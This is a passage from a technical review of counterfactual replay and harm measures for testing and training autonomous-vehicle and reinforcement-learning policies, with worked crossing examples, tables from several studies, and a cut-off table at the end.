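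In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this comparison starts only when the child becomes visible. A careful driver would already have slowed down by then, because there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but old drivers have much better safety records.

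A rough calculation supports the objection. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but that a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked at the same place. The calculation ignores that a slower car would also have arrived later.

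Waymo's comparison and this calculation can both be correct because they start from different moments. The software did better than the model driver from the moment the child appeared, but a slightly lower speed a few seconds earlier might have prevented the collision. A developer who screens only last-moment responses could therefore approve a policy that reacts very well but keeps driving too fast past schools.

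The estimated share of preventable collisions also depends strongly on the choice of model driver, according to *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). Waymo (2026) has since introduced a more realistic model of how a careful, competent human avoids collisions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Better models help, but the developer still has to choose one before seeing the results.

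### A screening procedure

The following procedure tries to avoid these problems.

1. Write down the unsafe event, the limit on its rate, the rewind rule, the policy or model driver for comparison, and the number of branches.
2. Draw episodes at random from normal operation, including safe ones.
3. From each rewind point, run the new policy and the old one under the same conditions.
4. Count every accident, including those in branches that start from safe episodes.
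5. Pass the policy only if the upper confidence limit for its accident rate is below the limit set in advance.
6. Give experts the new accidents and a sample of the averted ones, together with records that the model did not use.
7. If the policy changes afterwards, test it again on episodes that nobody used to improve it.

Testing safe episodes is essential because testing only accidents can't show whether a new policy would cause accidents in episodes that were safe. The table compares two alternatives to keeping speed at the crossing, using 1,000 recorded approaches, 300 of which ended in a crash. Each branch keeps the inferred road surface and resamples all other noise.

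| New action | Old crashes averted | Old crashes repeated | New crashes | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 225 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Swerve | 228 | 72 | 308 | 380 |

If an evaluator replayed only the 300 crashes, swerving and braking would each appear to prevent about three quarters of them, with swerving preventing slightly more. Over all 1,000 approaches, most of them on dry roads, swerving causes more crashes than the old policy did.

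If accidents are rare, a random sample may contain none. The evaluator can instead replay every recorded accident and, for example, one in a hundred safe episodes, counting each safe episode a hundred times. If one of those safe episodes ends in an accident when replayed, the estimated total rises by 100, so the sample of safe episodes can't be too small.

The limit should apply to the total because the total, unlike its split into repeated and new crashes, does not depend on the assumed mechanism. The split is still useful for finding cases that experts should see.

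A good overall result can also hide a serious weakness. *A Quantitative Method* points out that an automated vehicle can do worse than a skilled human in some scenarios and still have no higher collision probability overall, if it does better in others. Braking easily meets a 15% limit, but it still leads to a crash on 40% of icy approaches. Separate figures for ice would show the developer this risk, and the developer might then decide to keep the vehicle off the road in freezing weather.

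Setting the limit in advance prevents the developer from choosing one that the policy happens to meet. Hart and Knoll compared several thresholds and reported that zero gave the best results. Zero is a natural choice anyway, but an evaluator who used such a comparison to pick a less obvious value, such as 7%, would need new episodes to confirm it. Testing many versions of a policy causes the same problem as testing many actions, since one of them may pass by luck.

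A test report should cover uncertainty about the conditions as well as uncertainty from the limited number of runs. If the maximum acceptable crash rate is 15%, a policy with 10 crashes in 100 braking branches fails, because the upper 95% confidence bound is about 16%. With 100 crashes in 1,000 branches, the bound is about 12% and the policy passes. But both figures assume ice on 20% of approaches, and running more branches would not reveal an error in that assumption. If the true share is x, the crash rate under braking is 0.025 + 0.375x, which exceeds 15% once more than a third of approaches are icy.

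The Waymo study has the same gap. Its five repetitions always had the same result on whether a crash occurred, but they varied only the randomness in the software and the simulator. Scanlon and colleagues used a single reconstruction of each crash, apart from trying different traffic-light timings, and acknowledge that some of the avoided collisions were close calls. They suggest varying uncertain details, such as positions and speeds. A crash could then be reported as avoided in, say, 70% of the plausible reconstructions.

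### What a pass leaves open

A policy can pass because the test left out the conditions in which it fails. In the Waymo study, every record that gave the condition of the road surface listed it as dry, so the results provide no evidence about ice. Scanlon and colleagues also warn that automated vehicles may start kinds of crashes that humans don't, and that human drivers may misread them or behave differently around them. Archives of crashes between human drivers can't include these cases. The researchers add that judging the system by so few crashes would risk tailoring its design to those crashes.

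The other road users in a test may also behave unrealistically. In the Waymo study they don't try to avoid the collision, which Scanlon and colleagues consider a cautious assumption because real drivers often brake. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. A fixed path can make a policy look too safe if it was recorded from a driver who swerved to avoid the original vehicle. The new policy then benefits from the swerve even if its own behaviour would not have prompted it.

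Testing a policy in simulation hides risk when the simulated drivers react too well. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) copies a simulated scene in which one car follows another, then makes the leading car brake in the copy. A pilot test with the standard model of the following driver produced no collisions because that model keeps a very large gap, so the main experiment used drivers who ranged from timid to aggressive. In some generated crash scenarios, drivers react too badly instead. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, while those in two earlier generators mostly keep accelerating towards the tested vehicle. A policy that fails against these simulated drivers might do well in real traffic.

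The simulator can be wrong. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to infer the vehicles' paths from official crash reports, then recreates the crashes in a simulator. This makes many more crashes available for testing, but *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) says it is unclear whether simulations built from such reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

A developer can partly check a simulator by running the old policy in it and comparing the accident rate with the real one. If the rates differ, the developer has good reason to reject the simulator. A match is only weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for the new policy, which will take other actions and reach other states. Oberst and Sontag's sepsis model would probably have passed this check, since they had fitted it to the clinician's patients, but it still overestimated how well the policy that treated patients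 differently from the clinician would perform.

Developers therefore need to keep checking a policy after release, when they can compare its real accident rate with the predicted one. Waymo, for example, issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the correction worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The violations therefore continued, but the count alone doesn't show that the software made no difference, because it also depends on how long and how far the cars drove before and after the change.

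## Penalising harm measured against a default policy

A developer can also build safety into training by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an accident happens. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent accepts crashes in exchange for faster trips, and if it is too large, the agent may learn not to move at all. With the method of Lagrange multipliers, the developer instead sets a limit on accidents, and training automatically raises the penalty for as long as the policy exceeds that limit.

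Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, point out that this approach fails when some accidents are unavoidable. At the icy crossing, even a vehicle that always brakes crashes on 10% of approaches. If the limit is zero and each round of training adds the current crash rate to the penalty, the penalty grows by at least 0.10 every round. Eventually it outweighs the rest of the reward and learning becomes unstable.

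Developers often avoid the problem by starting every training episode inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe. The agent then rarely encounters situations that are close to unsafe, and may handle them badly when it does. In some environments, a gust or a reckless driver can also push the agent out of the kernel later. Vaskov and colleagues instead compare the agent with a default policy, a reference behaviour such as braking. They penalise the agent only for accidents that the default policy would have avoided or made less severe.

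### Harm relative to a default action

The comparison comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They measure how good an outcome is for the person affected by a number, its utility, and define the harm an action did in one episode as

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility of what happened)

The average covers every outcome the default action could have had, given what happened in the episode. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If a safe crossing has utility 1, a crash has utility 0 and braking is the default, the harm done by keeping speed in the recorded crash is 0.75, the probability that braking would have prevented the crash.

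Before the outcome is known, keeping speed has an expected harm of 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225. Its expected benefit is 0.025, because on 2.5% of approaches the vehicle gets through at speed but would have crashed under braking. Richens and colleagues prove that the two always add up as follows:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

At the crossing, this is 0.70 − 0.90 = 0.025 − 0.225. Two actions can therefore have the same expected utility but differ in harm. In the paper's main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.10, because half of the 20% it kills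 would have recovered untreated.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. They tested this on a model of how the antipsychotic aripiprazole reduces symptoms, fitted to randomised trial data. The default was to give no drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%. The 90% figure is less certain than the 2% figure because the model assumes that the same noise affects a patient at every dose, which the trials can't confirm.

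Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. Suppose an assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises the variance of the return never makes this trade. If it is cautious enough, it reduces or cancels the investment, because its objective treats market losses the same as losses it caused. An assistant that penalises harm measured against the default of leaving the investment unchanged never lowers Alice's expected return.

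Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed score that leaves out counterfactuals is safe in every environment. For example, a developer could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. Under mild conditions, some change in the environment will always make the best policy by that score do needless harm, even if the developer retrains the policy.

### A default outcome instead of a default action

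Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm relative to a default utility, the level of well-being that counts as normal in the situation. An action harms somebody if the outcome is below that level and choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, the evaluator may hold other facts of the episode fixed.

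Their example is an automated car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. The system assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence instead. Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision with the stationary car. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

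If the default action is to do nothing, the harm is zero, because doing nothing would have been worse for Bob. If the default is instead a utility of 1, steering into the fence harmed him. The evaluator holds fixed that his car never hit the stationary car, so Bob would have been unhurt without the fence. Beckers and colleagues add that this is not "strict" harm, because the alternative would actually have ended worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Making the alert the default action would also give a harm of 0.5.

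The two definitions also differ when one cause prevents another from acting. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Under a simple comparison with "Alice does not steal", she does no harm, because Bob loses the clubs either way. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, so they count Alice's theft as harm. Richens and colleagues get the same result by leaving out Alice's effect on Eve. Their method requires the evaluator to choose which effects to leave out, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives too much freedom to tailor the result.

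Their main objection is that, under this measure, a default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero. The measured harm is also zero if braking is the default and a vehicle brakes but slides on ice into another car. This is convenient in training, where the penalty should not punish the agent for bad luck, but it conflicts with the ordinary judgment that the other driver was harmed.

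In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatments 1 and 2 harm 16% and 20% of patients, instead of 0% and 10%. The default is now that the patient is cured, and the evaluator compares each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients whose deaths it causes. Another 20% die after treatment 1, and 80% of them would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients.

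Beckers and colleagues also object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital does no harm by treating nobody. This is a serious problem for an agent that only minimises harm, but less so for one that weighs harm against utility. Treatment 2 has a penalised utility of 0.80 − 0.10λ, against 0.50 for no treatment, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3.

Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition can attribute harm to harmless actions and can be computed only in small models, which rules out their own dose example. For training a vehicle, the practical argument is probably decisive. Vaskov and colleagues chose a default policy because a developer can specify "brake", whereas setting a sensible default utility for every situation would require analysing all the states and actions.

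### How the default changes the verdict

Neither definition specifies which default to use. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

The default can also change which action looks best. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures the patient (utility 1) or, in say 2% of cases, kills them (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.02, so surgery looks better. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.01, so medication looks better.

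The table shows the expected harm of each action at the icy crossing, assuming that the road surface is the same under both actions and all other noise is independent.

| Action | Crash probability | Harm if braking is the default | Harm if keeping speed is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Keep speed | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0.38 | 0.363 | 0.308 |

If the default is to keep speed, an agent that only minimised harm would keep its speed and crash three times as often as necessary. An agent that weighs harm against utility would make the same mistake for any λ above 8, and Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 in the dose example. A developer who chooses the existing behaviour as the default because it is familiar can therefore cause the agent to keep a dangerous policy.

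### Three constraints for training

Vaskov and colleagues measure safety by a number that is zero or less in a safe state and rises with the severity of a violation. For each run, they take the worst violation that lies ahead, counting later violations somewhat less. They then consider three ways to compare the learned policy with the default:

- **Average.** The learned policy's expected worst violation, averaged over all starting states, must not exceed the default policy's.
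- **State by state.** The same must hold from every state that the agent visits.
- **Harm.** The evaluator compares the two policies under the same noise and counts only the cases in which the learned policy does worse. The average of these differences must be zero.

In a formula, the harm at a state is

harm = average over the noise of max(0, learned policy's worst violation − max(0, default policy's worst violation under the same noise))

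Because of the inner maximum, the agent must avoid worse violations than the default policy's but does not have to keep a larger safety margin. If the noise is known exactly, a copy of the default policy meets all three constraints, so the penalty no longer has to grow without bound.

To see how the constraints differ, suppose the crossing lies on a mountain pass where 80% of approaches are icy, and the agent always swerves. Swerving leads to a crash on 17% of approaches (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.45), while braking would lead to a crash on 32.5% (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.025).

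| Constraint | Vehicle without an ice sensor | Vehicle with an ice sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Met (0.17 against 0.325) | Met (0.17 against 0.325) |
| State by state | Met (0.17 against 0.325) | Broken on dry roads (0.45 against 0.025) |
| Harm | Broken (harm 0.14) | Broken (harm 0.06 on ice, 0.44 on dry roads) |

Under the average constraint, crashes that swerving prevents on ice offset crashes it causes on dry roads. The state-by-state constraint stops this only if the recorded state distinguishes the two surfaces. Even then, gains and losses from the remaining noise cancel within each state. Under the harm constraint, gains cannot offset losses, because the maximum sets every gain to zero before averaging.

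Training under the harm constraint repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy for 24 time steps in many copies of the simulator, and store the states, actions, rewards, violations and noise.
2. From each state visited, run the default policy for four or five steps with the stored noise.
3. Estimate what would have followed those steps with a neural network trained to predict the default policy's later violations.
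4. Compute the harm from the difference, and find the largest harm in the rest of the episode.
5. Change the policy to increase the reward minus the penalty weight times the harm.
6. Raise the penalty weight if the policy still does harm.

The network in step 3 predicts an average over fresh noise, so the comparison uses the original noise only for a short time. For the rover described below, five steps last 2.5 seconds.

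### The rover and the truck

Vaskov and colleagues tested the constraints in two simulations. In one, a rover drove through a U-shaped corridor on ground with uncertain friction, and the default policy braked as hard as possible while steering towards the middle. In the other, a truck had to park its trailer, and the default policy braked with the wheels held at their current angle. In half of the rover tests and 22% of the truck tests, the vehicle started in a state from which the default policy would not have kept it safe.

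The researchers trained policies under two versions of each constraint, one that limits the size of the violation or harm and one that limits its probability. For comparison, they also trained policies with a penalty for every violation, starting only from states they judged safe. The table gives the share of 20,000 test runs in which the learned policy did harm.

| Constraint | Rover, size | Rover, probability | Truck, size | Truck, probability |
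|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every violation, safe starts only | 10% | 5% | 18% | 16% |
| Average | 6% | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| State by state | 5% | 3% | 14% | 18% |
| Harm | 5% | 2% | 11% | 17% |

The harm constraint gave the lowest figure in both simulations, but in a different version each time. In the truck simulation, violations count for more at higher speed, so after a bad start the agent causes no harm only if it brakes as hard as possible. The training algorithm picks actions at random around a preferred value and almost never hits that maximum, so limiting the probability of harm gives the agent no credit for braking almost hard enough.

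Policies trained to avoid harm would be expected to do less of it, so the other measures are better evidence. Among runs that started where the default policy would have stayed safe, the best harm-constrained rover reached its goal without a violation in 99%, compared with 97% for the best alternative. For the truck, the figures were 93% and 92%. These differences are small, and there is no indication of how much each figure would vary if the training were repeated. A stronger result is that the truck trained to limit the size of harm had the fewest and least severe violations overall.

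The extra simulations and networks lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck. Both experiments gave the algorithm the exact noise from the simulator, so it never had to infer it. The default policies were also simple, and a weak default policy leaves some avoidable crashes unpenalised. If the default is to brake, for example, the agent is not penalised for a crash that only steering could have prevented. Even so, the learned policies stayed safe in some cases where the default did not, more often with the truck than with the rover.

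### The harm rate

Hospitals have only logs, in which the noise is unknown. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) measures harm by the harm rate, the probability that a person in a given state does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. The paper's example has four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but makes two of the four patients worse off at each step, so the harm rate is 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of 1/4.

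The harm rate depends on how the outcomes of the two actions go together in the same person. Li and colleagues assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (rho), which gives

harm rate = Φ((mean under the reference action − mean under the chosen action) / s)

s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, s is the standard deviation of their difference, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

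Suppose the chosen action has a mean outcome of 10, the reference action has a mean of 8, and both standard deviations are 3. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, s = √18 = 4.24 and the harm rate is Φ(−2/4.24) = 0.32. With a correlation of 0.8, s = √3.6 = 1.90 and the harm rate is Φ(−2/1.90) = 0.15. With a correlation of 1, everybody gains exactly 2 and the harm rate is zero. Data cannot show which harm rate is right, just as they could not show how many crashes at the crossing were newly caused. Li and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several correlations.

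Their algorithm first estimates the means and standard deviations from the log, computes the harm rate for each logged action, and subtracts β × harm rate from the logged outcome, where β is the weight of the penalty. It then trains a policy on the adjusted log with fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly fits a function to predict each action's total future reward. Because the penalty only changes the log, a developer can combine it with other methods that learn from logs. The researchers prove that the learned policy approaches the best one for the penalised outcome as the log grows, provided that the estimated harm rates approach the true ones, which requires the right correlation.

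The harm rate covers only the outcome at the current step, so it is unsuitable for many accidents. Three seconds before a crash, a vehicle that keeps its speed is not yet worse off than one that brakes, so there would be no harm to penalise at the moment of the action that causes the crash. The constraint of Vaskov and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing everything that follows the action.

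In a simulation with a simple linear environment, a light penalty worked well and a heavy one did not:

| Policy | Outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

Raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 hardly reduced the harm but halved the outcome, leaving it well below that of random actions. A developer should therefore try several values of β and stop raising it where the harm levels off.

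Li and colleagues also used a data set of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients followed for 60 months, with four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. Without a penalty, the learned policy had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With β at 5 or 7, the harm rate fell by 58–76%, depending on the penalty and the assumed correlation, and the outcome fell by 13–19%. The treatments in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

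Two features of the evaluation make these figures less reliable. The harm rate of the policy without a penalty is 0.268 at all three correlations tested, although by the formula it should change with the correlation. The researchers seem to have scored every policy with a single correlation, so the results do not show how uncertain the harm rates are. They also reweighted each month separately instead of multiplying the weights over time, so the estimates describe patients in the states that the old treatments led to, which may differ from those the new policy would produce.

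### When avoiding harm lowers average welfare

Giving extra weight to harm can worsen the average outcome, as with the earlier rule that counted each newly caused crash four times. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues show that the two sides in the dispute about personalised medicine also differ in their choice of this weight, λ. Dawid and Senn prefer the treatment with the better average result, which corresponds to λ = 0. Mueller and Pearl would also give weight to the number of patients a treatment harms, which corresponds to a λ above zero with no treatment as the default.

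Giving harm extra weight can increase the total number of crashes, as the mountain pass example shows. In 1,000 approaches without an ice sensor, swerving instead of braking prevents about 291 crashes and causes 136 new ones, so total crashes fall from 325 to 170. The harm constraint still rules out swerving, as does a harm penalty with λ above about 1.1. Because nobody can tell in advance which vehicles would be among the 136, swerving lowers the risk for everyone who crosses the pass, and they would presumably choose it before setting out.

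Giving harm extra weight is more plausible when the victim is known beforehand. Beckers and colleagues use the case of a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Adding up utilities favours the killing, while measuring harm against everyone's current health rules it out. They also note that people judge a policy more harshly if its harm falls on one identifiable group. But if the recorded state shows who would do worse, comparing fresh-draw probabilities for each state already reveals the problem without any assumption about the correlation, as it does for a vehicle with an ice sensor on a dry road.

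In the rover and truck simulations, avoiding harm did not have to make the agent less successful. The best harm-constrained policy in each reached its goal slightly more often than any policy trained another way. Braking is usually a good response in those simulations but a poor one on the pass, where the constraint favours it only because the developer made it the default. If swerving were the default, braking would have an expected harm of 0.29, and the same constraint would forbid it.

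## Retraining a policy on corrections found by replay

A branch that avoids the accident already contains a better action, which the agent would have to find by trial and error if the developer only penalised harm. For example, if the vehicle crashes at speed but crosses safely in a branch where it brakes, the developer can train the policy on that branch's states and actions. The same approach works for harmless failures, such as a vehicle waiting at a junction until its time runs out, and much of the evidence comes from such failures.

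### From turning back time to proposing safer actions

The earliest version used rewinding only to give the agent more practice. In *Time manipulation technique for speeding up reinforcement learning in simulations*, Kormushev, Nomoto and colleagues (2009) trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. Training normally restarts from the beginning after every failure, so the agent gets very little practice near the states where it fails. The researchers instead moved the simulation back to the middle of the failed attempt and kept everything the agent had learned, so that it would try other actions. After 50,000 training steps, the agent could balance the pole for about 268,000 steps, compared with 90,000 after ordinary training. They reported an average gain in learning speed of 260% across all training lengths, though the gain was often small after short training.

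*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that chooses which states to restore by testing the policy. RARE regularly interrupts training to measure how well the current policy does from each of a set of saved states. It estimates the regret for each state as the best result seen so far from similar states minus the current result, and starts later episodes more often from states with high regret. On one racing map, agents trained with RARE reached the goal with an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for a method that restored rarely visited states and 0.50 for one that always started from the beginning. These averages exclude agents that never learned to reach the goal.

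Regret is a better guide than the failure rate because some failures are unavoidable. On a map where even a good policy often crashed from certain states, a version of RARE without the regret estimate spent too much of its training on those states.

In both methods, the agent still has to discover the better action. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used a language model to suggest one. Their agent was a simulated cleaning robot. They used a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a complete description of the environment, to find every state in which the policy's action could lead directly to an unsafe event. They gave the language model each mistake with a description of the environment, and it proposed another action. They then made the policy take the proposed actions in those states, without retraining it, and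 ran the model checker again.

The probability of running out of energy fell from 0.603 to 0.406. A simpler repair, which replaced each faulty action with the policy's second choice, raised the probability to 0.660. A replacement that avoids the immediate danger can therefore make the whole policy less safe. Gross and Spieker's method also goes back only one step, which would be too late to brake at the icy crossing.

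### How *CounterPlay* finds a correction

*CounterPlay* improves a driving policy trained by self-play, in which one policy drives all the vehicles in a simulated scene and learns from how they interact. The policy had already trained on 100 billion transitions, each a single step by one vehicle. Further self-play mostly repeated the remaining failures. The most common failure was a timeout, in which the vehicle kept yielding to other traffic until the deadline passed.

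The policy takes its driving style as an input. During the original training, the weights of the reward for matters such as safety, comfort and speed varied between vehicles, and the policy received these weights along with its view of the road. The same network can therefore drive cautiously or aggressively. The method uses this to search for corrections:

1. **Choose the rewind point.** A critic has estimated the remaining reward throughout the failed run. The method takes the highest estimate in a window from 0.5 to 6 seconds before the failure, and the estimate at the failure itself. It goes back to the latest saved state in the window whose estimate is at least halfway between the two. If the highest estimate was 8 and the estimate at the failure was −2, it picks the latest state with a value of at least 3.
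2. **Retry in five styles.** From that state it runs a factual branch in the original style and five retries, which range from cautious to aggressive. All six use the same random draws for choosing actions. The goal and the deadline stay the same, and the other vehicles react to what happens.
3. **Reject harmful retries.** A retry has to reach the goal in time without colliding or leaving the road. It also fails if any other vehicle collides or leaves the road when it did not do so in the factual branch, or does so earlier. To check this, the simulation continues to the deadline even after the retrying vehicle has arrived.
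4. **Verify.** The method picks the best remaining retry and runs it again, together with the factual branch, using fresh random draws. If the retry fails any of the same conditions, the method discards every retry from that search.
5. **Distil.** The policy learns to drive in its normal style as it drove in the successful retry.

Distillation trains one policy, the student, to reproduce the action probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are the same network, with the teacher set to the style that worked and the student set to the normal style used after deployment. Training reduces the following loss:

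loss = average over steps of [sum over actions of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)]

Suppose that at one step the teacher enters the junction with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, while the student enters with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.9. The loss at that step is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) = 1.36. If training raises the student's probability of entering to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.09. The student continues to train through ordinary self-play at the same time.

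About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those retries passed verification, so roughly one search in three produced a lesson. The whole procedure used one billion additional transitions, equal to 1% of the original training, and the branches used 27% of these.

### What the corrections changed

The main test used 1,000 driving tasks with a lot of interaction between vehicles, each run in eight kinds of traffic. A run scored zero if the vehicle missed its goal, caused a collision or left the road, and otherwise got up to 100 points for comfort and lane keeping. *CounterPlay* raised the average score from 58.5 to 66.6. Ordinary self-play with the same amount of extra simulation reached 58.7.

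The next table groups the 8,000 runs by their outcome under the original policy and gives the share of each group in which the retrained policies reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Outcome under the original policy | Share of runs | Success after continued self-play | Success after *CounterPlay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Timeout | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
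| Collision, at fault | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Collision, not at fault | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 33.3% | 40.7% |

About nine tenths of the retrained policy's advantage in successful runs comes from fewer timeouts. Retraining reduced at-fault collisions from 3.75% of runs to 2.57%, but continued self-play reduced them further, to 2.17%. That difference is partly expected, since a vehicle that keeps waiting has fewer chances to hit anything.

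A developer could also make the original policy less hesitant by setting it to the aggressive style. The researchers tested this and also trained a policy to imitate the aggressive style everywhere, without replay.

| Policy | Score, normal setting | At-fault collisions | Score, aggressive setting | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 3.75% | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| Continued self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% | 69.5 | 3.12% |
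| Imitates the aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.46% | 66.2 | 5.08% |
| *CounterPlay* | 66.6 | 2.57% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

The gain of eight points overstates the benefit of replay, because the original policy scores higher in its aggressive setting than the retrained policy does in its normal setting. Imitation without replay also produces most of that gain, but with many more collisions. The evidence for replay is stronger in the aggressive setting, where the retrained policy has the best score and the fewest at-fault collisions.

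Removing parts of the method shows which ones matter:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 66.6 |
| Always rewinds 10 decisions (1 second) | 62.8 |
| Always rewinds 30 decisions (3 seconds) | 65.2 |
| Always rewinds 50 decisions (5 seconds) | 64.6 |
| Retries in the original style only | 59.8 |
| Picks the retry with the highest reward under its own style | 63.4 |
| Learns from the same retries through rewards instead of distillation | 61.4 |
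| No verification | 66.2 |

The change of style matters most, probably because a hesitant policy that retries in the same style usually hesitates again. Choosing the rewind point from the critic's estimates works better than every fixed distance, although a fixed three-second rewind comes close. Verification hardly affects the score, but without it the at-fault collision rate was 3.1% instead of 2.57%. The difference is about 40 runs in 8,000, averaged over three training repetitions, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

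### Corrections from other sources

*CounterPlay* can find a correction only if one of its five styles produces it. The paper describes a method by Li and Kang (2026) that instead takes single actions from an expert or a reference controller. The method restores a state near the end of a failed drive, replaces one action, and keeps the replacement as a training example if it reduces the cost of the failure that follows. Replacing one action shows precisely which action to correct, but it is less suitable for timeouts, which result from a long series of decisions to wait. *CounterPlay*'s own results are consistent with this, since its one-second rewind did worst of the three fixed distances even though the retry could change every later action.

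*RefineDrive* (2026) also looks for small corrections, assuming that most of a failed path may have been reasonable. It first searches among paths that resemble the failed one, and assigns no correction if it finds no feasible path within its search budget. Some accidents cannot be avoided from the chosen state, and forcing a correction for them would teach the policy something arbitrary.

In *MAGMA-GEN*, a language model acts as a coach for robots that carry out long household and sorting tasks. The policy, a smaller language model, picks actions such as "take the cup", and separate programs move the arm. A grasp may fail through bad luck, but if the policy then orders the arm to put down an object it isn't holding, that order is a mistake. The coach reads the failed run, names the decision it considers wrong, and proposes either a replacement or an extra recovery action afterwards. The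 evaluator restores the state, tries the proposal under the same disturbances, and then lets the policy continue.

Of 3,114 proposals, only 54.5% passed this test. The researchers trained one policy on the tested proposals and another on untested ones, then gave both a set of tasks with deliberately injected errors, such as failed grasps. The policy trained on tested proposals recovered in 26.3% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the other policy and 1.7% without a coach. Unchecked diagnoses are therefore a poor source of training data, even when the language model making them has access to the full rules of the task.

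*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a motion planner, which computes movements from the exact positions of all objects. It divides each task into stages and saves the latest stable state in each one. After a failure, the planner tries to finish the task from the state saved in the most advanced stage, then from earlier ones if necessary. This method took 945 attempts and rescued 98.9% of the failed runs, compared with 3,781 attempts and 93.4% when the researchers saved a state every 50 steps and worked backwards.

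Wang and colleagues then gave the same data to four training methods and tested each policy in 1,400 new trials:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 67.3% |
| Imitate the expert's corrections (HG-DAgger) | 82.1% |
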